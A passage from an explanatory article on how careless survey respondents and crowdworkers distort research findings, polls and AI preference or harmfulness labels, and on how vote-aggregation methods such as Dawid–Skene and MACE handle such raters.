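| Questionnaire | Average, passed all checks | Average, failed a check | At clinical cutoff, everyone | At clinical cutoff, after exclusions | General population |
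|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypomania | 3.9 | 10.2 | 13.0% | 4.0% | 5% |
| Depression | 4.8 | 10.7 | 17.4% | 9.3% | 7% |
| Anxiety | 4.9 | 9.7 | 25.9% | 17.3% | 5% |

About 50 people reached the clinical cutoff for hypomania, a state of unusually high energy and mood, and about 38 of them had failed an infrequency item. A researcher who used the questionnaire to find people with hypomania would therefore have recruited mostly careless respondents. Anxiety remained high after careless respondents were excluded, which Zorowitz and colleagues attribute to the pandemic.

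Random clicking explains only part of the pattern. A fourth questionnaire measured anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, on a scale from 0 to 42. Clicking evenly across the options would give an average of 21, but the flagged group averaged only 10.8, not far above the 8.0 of everyone else. The right-hand options on that questionnaire meant fewer symptoms, so careless people looked healthier because they tended to choose options on the right. The same habit made them look more depressed on another questionnaire, although depression and anhedonia are closely related.

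When Zorowitz and colleagues analyzed the whole sample, hypomania, depression and anxiety scores correlated with almost every measure of how people played the game, including measures of theoretical interest such as whether people learned more from wins or from losses. Removing the people who had played no better than chance barely changed the results, but removing those who had failed an infrequency item eliminated many of the correlations. The smaller sample could not explain this, because removing the same number of people at random left most of the correlations in place. Without the infrequency check, the researchers write, they would have wrongly concluded that depression was linked to many aspects of performance.

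They then drew repeated samples of different sizes from their data, with the share of careless people fixed at 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. In each sample, they measured a correlation they had judged to be false, between depression and the difference in learning from wins and losses. Its average strength did not depend on sample size, but it was more likely to be statistically significant in larger samples, except when very few people were careless. The formula suggests that even this exception would disappear in large enough samples; theirs went up to only about 300 people.

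Depressed people might find it hard to concentrate, so the exclusions could have removed a true relationship. Zorowitz and colleagues tested this with 35 patients diagnosed with major depression and 17 healthy people, some of whom took part more than once. The patients failed an attention check in 10 of 45 sessions (22%), and the healthy people in 6 of 20 (30%). The sample is too small to settle the question, but the results give no sign that the checks mainly removed depressed people. The researchers also did not know for certain who had been careless in the main study.

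A second study, of 393 people, used a harder task and different questionnaires. It found the same kind of false correlations, and 14% of participants failed an infrequency item. But this time, removing people who did badly on the task was enough to eliminate the correlations. Checks on one part of a study can therefore protect the results from another part, but researchers can't count on it.

Other evidence suggests that people who answer surveys carelessly also take tests carelessly. *Insufficient Effort Responding as a Potential Confound* (2021) reports that careless respondents did worse on objective tests in data from a training study of 243 people. The problem could easily go unnoticed, since only 39% of the 49 recent online studies that Zorowitz and colleagues reviewed checked for carelessness in the questionnaires, while 80% checked for it in the task. *Careless Responding*, a reanalysis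 of data from three high-profile articles, found that many of their effects would have been larger, sometimes dramatically, if the original researchers had not rigorously removed careless participants.

### When a relationship weakens, grows or reverses

The earlier formula assumed that the two measures were unrelated within each group. If they are related, the pooled covariance has three parts:

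covariance = (1 − *p*)*c*ₐ + *pc*ₙ + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*₁*d*₂.

Here *c*ₐ is the covariance among attentive people and *c*ₙ is the covariance among careless people. The first part is the real relationship, reduced because careless people don't contribute to it. The second comes from patterns in careless answers, such as choosing the same option for both questions. The third comes from the shifted averages.

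**Weakening.** If careless people answer the two questions independently and their averages match everyone else's, only the first part remains and the relationship shrinks, as the traditional view of careless answers predicts. The students in Ertuna and colleagues' study came close to this case. After screening, the correlations between their sustainability scores and two related scales rose from 0.35 to 0.38 and from 0.29 to 0.32, and neither change was statistically significant.

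*Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* (Kam, 2019) found larger changes. 436 students in Shanghai rated their own personality and their roommate's. After Kam removed those who had failed most of five instructed items, the correlation between students' ratings of their own conscientiousness and their roommates' ratings of it rose from 0.39 to 0.53. Agreement also rose for three of the four other traits that Kam could compare. There is no obvious reason for a careless student's errors to match a roommate's opinion, so these errors mostly hide the real agreement.

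Huang, Liu and Bowling used a personality questionnaire, a simulation and a sample of employees to show that careless answers can strengthen an observed correlation when the attentive averages are away from the midpoint. This challenged the view that careless answers only weaken relationships. In the formula, careless answers near the middle make *d*₁ and *d*₂ large. Their product is positive, and adds to any positive relationship, if attentive people score low on both measures or high on both. It is negative if they score low on one and high on the other.

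Careless answers could have this effect when developers ask raters to score each chatbot reply for both accuracy and politeness. Suppose attentive raters average 4.5 out of 5 on both, and careless raters average 3. Because the careless raters' averages are 1.5 points lower on both, combining the two groups makes accuracy and politeness appear more closely related across raters than they are.

Having a different person provide the second measure does not always solve the problem. Huang, Bowling and colleagues argue that carelessness can create a false link between employees' survey answers and their supervisors' ratings of their job performance. An employee who puts little effort into a survey may also put little effort into the job, so both measures can shift even if the supervisor rates carefully.

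Careless answers can also change which traits a questionnaire seems to measure. Researchers identify traits with factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Kam's questionnaire was designed to measure six traits, including honesty. In the full sample, honesty did not emerge as a trait in either the self-ratings or the roommate ratings. Once Kam removed the careless students, it emerged in both, with seven of its ten questions grouping together in the self-ratings and nine in the roommate ratings. Ertuna and colleagues cite a simulation in which a correct one-trait model was rejected when just 10% of respondents answered reverse-worded items carelessly.

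Kam also concluded that careless students had inflated the correlations between different traits, because seven were significant in the full sample and only three after the exclusions. That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because it happened partly because the estimates had become less certain. Among the self-ratings, the correlations actually rose on average from about 0.05 to 0.10 after the exclusions, ignoring their signs. The missing honesty trait is better evidence that careless answers distorted the data.

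A correlation changes sign if the second and third parts of the formula outweigh the first. Suppose answers to two contradictory statements have a correlation of −0.6 among attentive people and +0.8 among careless people, who answer both similarly. If both groups have the same averages and spread of answers, the pooled correlation becomes positive once more than 43% of respondents are careless. The threshold is lower if careless people tend to agree with both statements while attentive people average near the middle, because the difference in averages also makes the correlation more positive. By 2024, MTurk samples contained that many careless people, which a well-run survey never should.

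### Contradictory statements on Mechanical Turk

Kay wrote 27 pairs of statements that a careful person should answer in opposite ways, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". In 2024, Kay gave them to 100 people on Connect, 100 on Prolific and 400 on MTurk without any filter, and to another 600 MTurk workers who had each completed more than 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 95%. All four groups earned $1.15 for the same survey.

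All 27 pairs had negative correlations on both Connect and Prolific. Kay used a strict significance threshold because of the number of pairs, and 21 pairs met it on Connect and 23 on Prolific. On MTurk, 26 of the 27 pairs had significantly positive correlations, both in the open sample and among the experienced workers. For example, MTurk workers who said they slept soundly were also more likely to say they found it hard to get a good night's rest.

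Kay then applied three common screening rules, which excluded anyone who took less than two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half of the survey's items in a row, or failed at least two of four instructed items. The table shows the correlations for five of the pairs.

| Pair of statements | Connect | Prolific | Open MTurk | Open MTurk, screened | Experienced MTurk | Experienced MTurk, screened |
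|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gets sick / almost always has a cold | −0.25 | −0.36 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Sleeps soundly / finds it hard to sleep well | −0.83 | −0.66 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Talks a lot / rarely talks | −0.56 | −0.48 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Extrovert / introvert | −0.85 | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Democrat / Republican | −0.64 | −0.64 | 0.09 | −0.11 | 0.10 | −0.23 |

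The rules removed 47% of the open sample, but 18 of the 27 pairs still had significantly positive correlations. The rules removed 61% of the experienced workers, and seven pairs remained significantly positive. Only the pair about political parties became significantly negative. Kay suspects that workers noticed its capital letters or took more care because they thought their party might qualify them for future studies.

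A few of the pairs were not perfect opposites. As Kay points out, someone can like to play it safe and still find danger exciting. But this would have weakened the negative correlations on every platform, so it can't explain why the same statements correlated negatively on Connect and Prolific but positively on MTurk.

Kay also calculated a correlation within each person's answers across the pairs. It was positive for about 48% of the open MTurk sample and 43% of the experienced workers, but for only 1% of people on Connect and nobody on Prolific. The true share of MTurk workers who ignored the wording could be up to about twice as high, because someone who clicks without reading has roughly an even chance of a negative correlation. That would be in line with the 95% of MTurk workers who failed Esch and colleagues' infrequency scale a few months earlier.

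Some workers probably didn't understand the questions. When Kay asked workers in the open sample whether they were a large language model, 37% said yes and 27% answered "English", perhaps because they thought the question was about the language they spoke. Everyone on Connect said no.

Kay concludes that the average MTurk dataset "simply cannot be trusted", but makes an exception for samples collected many years ago. The conclusion is fair for unfiltered samples from the platform's last years, and the screening results show that a few standard checks could not make those samples reliable. It should not be applied to data from years when the workers were more attentive.

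The experienced workers are the most worrying group for anyone who hires raters by reputation, because the screening rules removed a larger share of them than of the open sample. Their approval rates were still above 95%, so many of them must have been paid for careless answers in earlier tasks.

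## Which people, groups and questions the errors fall on

The rate of careless answering varies widely between raters and between questions. If 10% of all ratings are careless, the share may be 2% among some raters and 50% among others, and it may be higher for long comparisons than for short ones. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the answers from one group or to one question.

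### Personality and motivation

The personality of careless people is hard to study with questionnaires, because they answer those carelessly too. Bowling et al. (2016) instead asked people who knew them. According to Quartz's *Careless people are skewing the results of scientific studies*, acquaintances rated careless respondents as less pleasant, less conscientious and less emotionally stable than others. Careless students also had lower grades and skipped more classes.

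*Personality and Survey Satisficing* reports a similar pattern for two shortcuts, straightlining and choosing the midpoint. People who were less conscientious, less agreeable or lower in cognitive ability took these shortcuts more often, online and in face-to-face interviews. But a dissertation by Kupffer studied forced-choice questionnaires, in which people choose between statements instead of rating each one, and found no support for a link between careless answering and personality or education. Careless answering was related to intelligence and self-reported motivation. The forced-choice format is closer to a preference label, so personality may be a weak guide to who will rate chatbot replies carelessly. In a study of AI preference data discussed later, traits also failed to predict which raters were inconsistent.

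Gauthier (2026), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, measured the personality and motivation of students at the University of Ottawa before they took part in other studies, then combined several indirect tests to classify each student as careful or careless at the start and end of a survey. Across 18 datasets with 5,014 students, more conscientious students were slightly less likely to be careless, with a correlation of −0.16 at the start and −0.13 at the end. Students who saw no reason to take part in research were slightly more likely to be careless, with a correlation of about 0.1 at both points. Conscientiousness accounted for less than 3% of the variation in carelessness, although a better measure than Gauthier's two questions might have accounted for more.

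In a further analysis of 23 datasets, Gauthier concluded that carelessness depended mostly on personal characteristics, and little on the survey's length, its topic or the time of the semester. Students who saw no point in research were more likely to be careless throughout. Those who generally acted out of interest or personal values were less likely to be careless at the start, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

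That conclusion holds only for the settings Gauthier compared, all online surveys of students at one university. Larger changes of setting can matter a great deal. Quartz reports that when a graduate student working with Bowling brought participants into a laboratory, careless answers virtually disappeared, which ruined the planned study of carelessness. Motivation may help explain which people are careless in a given setting, even if the setting determines how many there are.

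People who respond carelessly early in a survey tend to do so later too. In Gauthier's data, being flagged at the start correlated 0.47 with being flagged at the end. Given the flag rates, this implies that about two-thirds of the students flagged at the start were flagged again at the end, compared with about a fifth of the others.

There is less evidence about whether the same people are careless on different occasions. The poor grades and missed classes suggest a lasting habit. But the people who looked most careless on Zorowitz and colleagues' questionnaires mostly did not look careless in the fishing game, so a rater's record on one kind of task may be a poor guide to their work on another. AI use on Prolific, by contrast, was concentrated in a few heavy users.

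### Respondents who claim to be young or Hispanic

The best evidence on groups comes from a Pew Research Center study, *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 62,639 interviews from 2019. The respondents came from six sources: three opt-in sources, one crowdwork site, and two panels recruited from random samples of home addresses.

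The researchers called a respondent "bogus" for doing any of four things:

- taking the survey more than once
- claiming to live outside the United States
- giving two or more written answers that had nothing to do with the question
- giving a favourable answer to all seven questions about political leaders and a health care law

This definition is broader than carelessness, because someone who takes a survey twice may read it closely both times. It covered 7% of respondents from the crowdwork site, 4% to 6% from the opt-in sources and 1% from the address-based panels.

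Bogus respondents tended to approve of whatever they were asked about. Among them, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of the health care law passed under President Obama, an unusual combination. This is partly because approving of everything was enough to count as bogus. But when Kennedy and colleagues excluded the people who approved of everything, 71% of the respondents who had given irrelevant written answers still approved of the law, compared with 56% of the whole sample.

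To test whether people were choosing whichever option came first, the researchers repeated the survey on two of the opt-in sources and showed half the respondents the negative answers first. The same share of people approved of everything in both halves, 1% on one source and 3% on the other. In the original survey, 93% of those who approved of everything had passed an attention check. They were reading enough to find the favourable answer. The researchers suspect these people took every survey for market research and wanted to please the sponsor. Some respondents wrote "Great product" in reply to questions that had nothing to do with products.

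A rater who tries to please could give every chatbot reply a high score, and reversing the scale on the screen would not help. Choosing between two replies is less vulnerable to this habit because neither choice is the obviously positive answer. Kennedy and colleagues asked a similar question, whether people trusted Democrats or Republicans more on the economy, and removing the bogus respondents changed the results by at most one percentage point.

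The bogus respondents were also concentrated in particular groups. Among them, 30% said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. Removing the bogus respondents from the crowdwork sample lowered Trump's approval rating from 35% to 31% overall, but from 44% to 26% among people who said they were Hispanic.

Random clicking alone can produce this kind of concentration, because the smaller a group is, the more easily false members can distort its results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 respondents answer "Are you Hispanic?" by coin toss, and 10% of the other 950 are Hispanic. The group recorded as Hispanic then contains 95 genuine members and 25 random clickers, who make up 21% of it. The other 25 clickers make up only 3% of the group recorded as non-Hispanic.

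For Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Mercer and Lau gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults from three opt-in sources and three address-based panels, then compared the results with government statistics. Estimates from the opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and those from the panels by 2.6. On the questions where the researchers could compare groups, the average error in the opt-in samples was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 2.6 for people aged 65 and over.

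Much of the error seems to have come from people who said yes regardless of the question. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, as did 15% of those under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults. In the address-based panels, the figures were 1% to 2%. Between 6% and 9% of opt-in respondents also claimed to have received at least three of four government benefits in the past year, which is true of about 0.1% of American adults.

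Pew Research Center cautions that these results don't mean young or Hispanic people are less honest. People who answer other questions falsely probably give false ages and ethnicities too, sometimes because they think it will qualify them for a survey. Respondents who gave their age as 65 or over had almost no such answers, possibly because the menu for year of birth listed recent years first, so pretending to be old took more scrolling.

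Respondents wrongly counted as members of a group can even reverse the difference between that group and another. Kennedy's *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith* uses data from the same six samples to give the share of adults in each group who said they had served in the military.

| Group | Government benchmark | Address-based panels | Opt-in samples |
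|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 8% | 12% | 19% |
| Aged 18–34 | 4% | 7% | 27% |
| Aged 35–54 | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Aged 55 and over | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| White | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Black | 9% | 15% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 9% | 29% |

Older Americans are more than three times as likely as young ones to have served in the military, but in the opt-in samples, service was most common among the young. On at least one question, though, the opt-in samples were closer to the benchmark than the address-based panels. They put the share of adults with a retirement savings account at 46% and the panels put it at 51%, against a benchmark of 33%.

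Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, or counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily. This assumes that people belong to the groups they claim. If many of the apparent young Hispanic respondents are neither young nor Hispanic, weighting makes their false answers count for more. The usual attention checks and speeding tests don't solve the problem either. In the 2020 study, 76% of bogus respondents passed both, and bogus respondents on the crowdwork site took longer than everyone else.

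### False estimates of rare views

People who say yes to everything inflate rare answers even more than the coin-tossing raters in the earlier example of harmful replies. Suppose 2% of a group hold a view, and 10% of the people sampled say yes to everything. The yes-sayers contribute 10 percentage points and the other 90% contribute 1.8 (0.90 × 2%), so the poll shows 11.8%, about six times the true share. Roughly 85% of the people who appear to hold the view are yes-sayers. If half the group held the view, the same yes-sayers would raise the result only from 50% to 55%.

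Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a February 2022 test that asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a class of nuclear submarine, which almost nobody is. The share who said yes was 12% among adults under 30, 24% among people who said they were Hispanic and 2% among everyone else. These percentages may be imprecise, because a survey with this question that Kennedy describes had only 569 respondents.

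In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". The finding received wide news coverage. Pew Research Center put the same question to its address-based panel a month later, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

Yes-sayers could explain this gap. If the true share was 3%, it would rise to 20% if yes-sayers made up about 17.5% of the young sample (0.825 × 3% + 17.5%). That is close to the 15% of apparent young adults who said yes to most questions in the 2021 opt-in samples. But yes-sayers cannot fully explain the poll's abortion result, in which 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's panel. Even if every yes-sayer had chosen an anti-abortion answer, the share would have risen from 23% to only about 36%. Either the poll contained more false answers, or its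 genuine respondents differed from young Americans in general.

Developers face the same risk when they compare how different groups rate a chatbot. If 2% of both young and older users find a reply offensive, but only the group labeled young includes many people who agree with every statement, the developer will see a generational difference that does not exist.

### Long sessions, phones and difficult questions

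Carelessness also depends on where a question comes in a survey. Bowling and colleagues estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses show notable carelessness, and that far more people are careless for part of a survey. Gauthier's surveys had 184 questions on average, and the share of students flagged rose only from about 33% at the start to 35% at the end. The older studies Gauthier reviews found clearer effects, in line with the evidence Cuskley and Sulik cite. For example, people given longer surveys repeated the same answer more often.

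Survey length seems to increase carelessness more when people are bored. *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding* cites a finding that people with little interest in a survey were more careless when it was long than when it was short. Repeated sessions can have a similar effect. A small study described in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* interviewed people who had answered questions over many months. They had coped by answering quickly, and their answers had become more neutral.

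If every rater sees the items in the same order, this decline concentrates errors on the last items, which get the most careless answers. Giving each rater a different order spreads the errors across the items but does not reduce their number.

Phones made little difference to how common carelessness was in Esch and colleagues' data, but they may affect what careless answers look like. Kennedy and colleagues found answers that people probably produced by repeatedly tapping the next word their phone suggested. One person, asked what they liked to do in a new city, wrote "Thanks for the update and for the update and for". Fewer than 1% of respondents gave such answers, but 99% of those who did so repeatedly were using a phone or tablet.

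Difficult questions seem to encourage shortcuts. Researchers checked the same survey's six open questions for answers copied from websites. They found 176 copied answers to a question that asked, in as much detail as possible, what elected leaders in Washington should get done. No other question had more than 78. Part of the difference may be that these copied answers were easier to detect, because 117 people pasted text from biographies of George Washington, which is easier to spot than a relevant paragraph about Congress.

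When people rate chatbot replies, the cost of a shortcut depends on how much careful reading would have helped. Suppose a careful rater picks the better of two replies with probability *a*, a rater who only skims them picks it with probability *s*, and a share *c* of raters skim. The average accuracy falls by

loss = *c*(*a* − *s*).

The accuracies in the following table are invented to show how the loss varies when 20% of raters skim.

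| Comparison | Careful rater correct | Skimming rater correct | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply is gibberish | 99% | 95% | 0.8 points |
| Both replies read well, but one contains a serious error | 85% | 45% | 8 points |
| Almost nobody can tell which is better | 55% | 50% | 1 point |

Careful reading helps most with comparisons that are difficult but possible to judge. On these, a skimmer may do worse than chance if the faulty reply is longer or sounds more confident. Accuracy falls further if more people skim when the replies are long and technical, as survey evidence suggests they would. Machine learning researchers call such errors instance-dependent noise, because the chance of a wrong label varies with the item.

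A rater who clicks without looking is right half the time on every comparison, so the errors that careful reading would have prevented fall mostly on the easiest ones. But developers can catch such raters by including a few comparisons with obvious answers. Raters who skim pass those tests, so the errors that remain after basic screening are likely to be mostly on subtle comparisons. Developers also need people most for those comparisons, since an AI judge can reject gibberish cheaply.

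### How deleting careless people changes the sample

The usual remedy is to delete careless respondents. Bowling told Quartz that this skews the results too, because a sample of only the most organized people doesn't represent the population. Kennedy and colleagues similarly consider it dubious to admit only workers with approval rates of at least 95% to polls meant to represent Americans of all abilities and education levels.

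Deleting flagged students probably has little effect on a sample's average personality scores. Gauthier's correlation of −0.16 implies that deleting the third of students who were flagged at the start would raise the sample's average conscientiousness by about 0.11 standard deviations.

Deleting careless respondents may also remove more people from some social groups than from others. Dutta, Saez and colleagues (2022), in *Too Busy and Couldn’t Care Less*, found that careless respondents in the United States reported longer working hours, less education and lower parental income than other respondents, but careless respondents in China did not. *Why don’t we care more about carelessness?* (2020) found more carelessness in Asian samples than in North American ones. In its second study, nearly a quarter of participants showed signs of carelessness, and excluding them changed the conclusions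 in significant but unpredictable ways. These comparisons share a weakness with the Pew data, because careless people may also report their working hours and income carelessly.

Whether deleting careless raters' answers does more good than harm depends on how those raters answered. Suppose that half of 1,000 raters work long hours. Of these, 60% prefer blunt replies, compared with 40% of the rest, so the true overall share is 50%. Suppose also that 20% of the raters who work long hours are careless, compared with 10% of the rest.

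Deleting the careless raters leaves 400 people with long hours and 450 others, and 49.4% of these 850 people prefer blunt replies. If the careless raters choose by coin toss, keeping them gives 49.5%, so deletion does not make the estimate more accurate. But if they all choose the blunt reply, perhaps because it is shorter, keeping them gives 57%, and deletion reduces the error from 7 points to less than 1.

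The developer could remove the rest of the error by giving slightly more weight to the remaining raters who work long hours. This works only if those raters share the deleted raters' preferences and reported their hours truthfully. The first condition may fail if people who skim at work also want shorter replies when they use a chatbot themselves. Their careless ratings would not measure that preference reliably, but deleting these raters would leave fewer people who share it in the sample.

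By contrast, if someone falsely claims to be a young Hispanic adult, deleting that impostor's answers makes the results for young Hispanic adults more representative.

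## What happens when careless labels are combined by voting

Developers can ask several people to label each item and keep the most common answer, instead of removing careless raters' answers. Majority voting works well when careless raters answer at random, but it can fail badly when they share an answering habit. In that case, the standard statistical correction can make the labels worse.

### When a majority is more accurate than its members

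Suppose raters have to say whether a text is harmful, and an attentive rater is right 80% of the time. If five of them vote, the majority is right whenever at least three are. Let *p* be the chance that one vote is right. If the votes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)².

With *p* = 0.8, this comes to 0.33 + 0.41 + 0.20, or 94%.

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each vote is independent and right more than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that independence is hard to achieve because people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes when they see the same misleading evidence or work under the same conditions.

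For example, suppose three-quarters of the texts are plain and attentive raters judge 95% of them correctly. In the other quarter, polite wording disguises the harm or a joke looks like a threat, and raters judge only 35% correctly. A single rater is still right 80% of the time overall. But the majority vote of five raters is right only 81% of the time, because they tend to be wrong about the same texts. A very large panel would be right 75% of the time, worse than one rater, because it would get nearly every misleading text wrong.

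### Coin-flippers and people who always click "harmless"

How careless raters affect the vote depends on what they do instead of reading. The table assumes that an attentive rater has an 80% chance of labeling each text correctly and that the developer draws each panel at random from a large pool.

| Raters in the pool | Text | One vote right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
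| All attentive | any | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 20% flip a coin | any | 74% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 20% always click "harmless" | harmful | 64% | 75% | 99.8% |
| | harmless | 84% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 40% flip a coin | any | 68% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 40% always click "harmless" | harmful | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| | harmless | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Raters who flip a coin make voting less efficient, but a developer can compensate by buying more labels. Even if 40% of raters flip a coin and the rest are right 80% of the time, the average vote is right 68% of the time (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%), so the majority vote of a large panel still converges on the correct label.

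More labels don't help if the same 40% of raters always click "harmless". Only attentive raters then vote correctly on a harmful text, and because they are right 80% of the time, just 48% of all votes are correct (0.6 × 80%). A majority vote of five raters identifies 46% of harmful texts, a vote of 101 identifies 34%, and a vote of 1,001 would identify about 10%. More raters stop helping once 37.5% of them always click "harmless", because exactly half of all votes are then correct (62.5% × 80%). In MTurk's last years, unfiltered samples probably had a higher share of careless workers than 37.5%, though these workers would not all have clicked the same option.

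Overall accuracy can hide this failure. If half the texts are harmful, individual votes from the pool with 40% "harmless"-clickers are right 68% of the time on average, the same as votes from the pool with 40% coin-flippers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jurors must be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent, not just on average.

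The problem is harder to notice when harmful texts are rare. If only 2% of texts are harmful, someone who always clicks "harmless" is right 98% of the time, and an employer who ranked raters by accuracy would put that person above every attentive rater. The five-person panels would label about 98% of texts correctly but miss more than half of the harmful ones.

### How the Dawid–Skene method works

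A developer who knew how each rater behaved could ignore the clickers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's behavior without knowing any true answers. They were studying errors in patient records, but their method became a standard way to combine crowdworkers' labels.

The method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. With two labels, the matrix comes down to the rater's sensitivity and specificity, here the shares of harmful and harmless texts that the rater labels correctly. The calculation goes as follows:

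1. Make a first guess at the labels, usually from the votes. If three of five raters called a text "harmful", give it a 60% chance of being harmful.
2. Treat those chances as if they were correct and estimate each rater's confusion matrix from them. A text with a 60% chance of being harmful counts as 0.6 of a harmful text and 0.4 of a harmless one. Also estimate what share of all the texts are harmful.
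3. Work out each text's chance of being harmful again, this time giving each vote the weight that the rater's matrix justifies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The odds that a text is harmful start at the estimated ratio of harmful to harmless texts. Each vote then multiplies them by

P(this vote if the text is harmful) / P(this vote if the text is harmless).

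| Rater | Calls a harmful text "harmful" | Calls a harmless text "harmful" | A "harmful" vote | A "harmless" vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 20% | multiplies the odds by 4 | divides the odds by 4 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | changes nothing | changes nothing |
| Always clicks "harmless" | 0% | 0% | never happens | changes nothing |
| Misread the instructions and swaps the labels | 20% | 80% | divides the odds by 4 | multiplies the odds by 4 |

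A rater whose answers don't depend on the text has the same percentage in both columns, so the ratio is 1 and their vote has no effect. A rater who swaps the labels is as useful as an attentive one, because the method can reverse their votes.

Suppose a panel has three attentive raters, each right 80% of the time, and two who always click "harmless". Two of the attentive raters call a text "harmful" and the third disagrees, so "harmless" wins by three votes to two. If half of all texts are harmful, the Dawid–Skene odds that this one is harmful are 4 × 4 × ¼ × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

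A simple majority of this panel would be right on 99% of harmless texts but only 51% of harmful ones, because all three attentive raters would have to be correct on a harmful text. With good estimates of the matrices, the Dawid–Skene method would be right on 90% of both.

The method easily identifies someone who always clicks "harmless". That person calls 0% of the supposedly harmful texts "harmful" and 0% of the supposedly harmless ones, however wrong the first guesses are. Someone who answers at random takes longer to identify, because their own votes helped produce the first guesses and so agree with them slightly more often than chance.

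*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven independent raters voting on each product name, and Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The advantage was larger, 8.7 to 10.8 points, when the simulated raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, which is a milder version of always clicking "harmless".

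### Later methods for finding spammers

Researchers who study labelling call a rater who answers without looking at the item a spammer. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turned this idea into a score:

spammer score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

A rater who flips a coin scores (0.5 + 0.5 − 1)² = 0, and one who always clicks "harmless" also scores (0 + 1 − 1)² = 0. An attentive rater in the example scores 0.36, and a perfect rater scores 1. Unlike accuracy, the score does not depend on how common harmful texts are.

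Raykar and Yu's algorithm gradually removes raters whose score is near zero and estimates the labels again from the rest. In simulations with five good raters, up to 100 spammers and 100 items, it identified almost 90% of the spammers, compared with about 40% for the ordinary Dawid–Skene calculation with a simple cutoff. But the final labels were only slightly more accurate, because Dawid–Skene already gives little weight to raters whose scores it estimates to be near zero. The main benefit is that an employer can stop paying the spammers.

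*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model, in which a rater either tries and gives the true label, or spams and picks from a personal distribution of favourite answers. A rater's competence is the chance that they try. The model suits people who are careless for only part of a task, because the same rater can try on one item and spam on the next. But it assumes that anyone who tries is right, so honest mistakes on difficult items lower a rater's competence score just as spamming does.

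On three sets of MTurk labels with expert answers for comparison, majority voting was 90%, 93%, and 99% accurate, and MACE was 93%, 94%, and 99% accurate. Most of these workers were good, so majority voting left few errors to correct. In simulations with mostly bad raters, MACE needed fewer good raters than majority voting did to recover the right labels. Recovering them was harder when the bad raters always chose the first label than when they chose at random.

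Another successor, GLAD, estimates both how difficult each item is and how able each rater is. This could help when people are careless mainly on long or technical items. Researchers still use the older methods as baselines. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), for example, compares its own method with established ones including majority voting, Dawid–Skene, GLAD and MACE.

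### Too few labels to judge the raters

These methods estimate each rater's reliability by comparing their answers with other raters' answers, so they need many overlapping labels. With only one label per item, which is common for preference labels, there is nothing to compare. In Raykar and Yu's simulations, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and their new algorithm were about equally accurate when each rater labelled only a few items.

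Rare categories cause a similar problem. If 2% of texts are harmful, a rater who labels 100 texts sees about two harmful ones. A rater who flips a coin for each label has a one-in-four chance of labeling both "harmful", which would make their sensitivity look perfect. Raykar and Yu found that majority voting seemed to do better than either of the more complex methods when one category was rare. This is unfortunate for safety work, where the rare category is often the one that matters.

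Developers can reduce both problems by adding items with known answers. For *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual dataset, researchers fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used each rater's errors on it to initialize Dawid–Skene. The trusted items have to include enough rare cases, or developers will learn little about which raters miss those cases.

### When careless raters agree with each other

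Voting fails more seriously when careless raters share a habit that depends on the item. A rater who clicks "harmless" every time is easy to discount because the answer never varies. Suppose that two of five raters skim each text and call it "harmful" only if they see a swear word. Half of the texts are harmful, and the swear-word rule is right for 60% of the harmful texts and 60% of the harmless ones. The other three raters are attentive and right 80% of the time.

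A majority vote of these five raters is right on 80% of texts. The two skimmers give the same label, so they are outvoted only when all three attentive raters disagree with them. When the skimmers are wrong, the majority is therefore right only if all three attentive raters are right.

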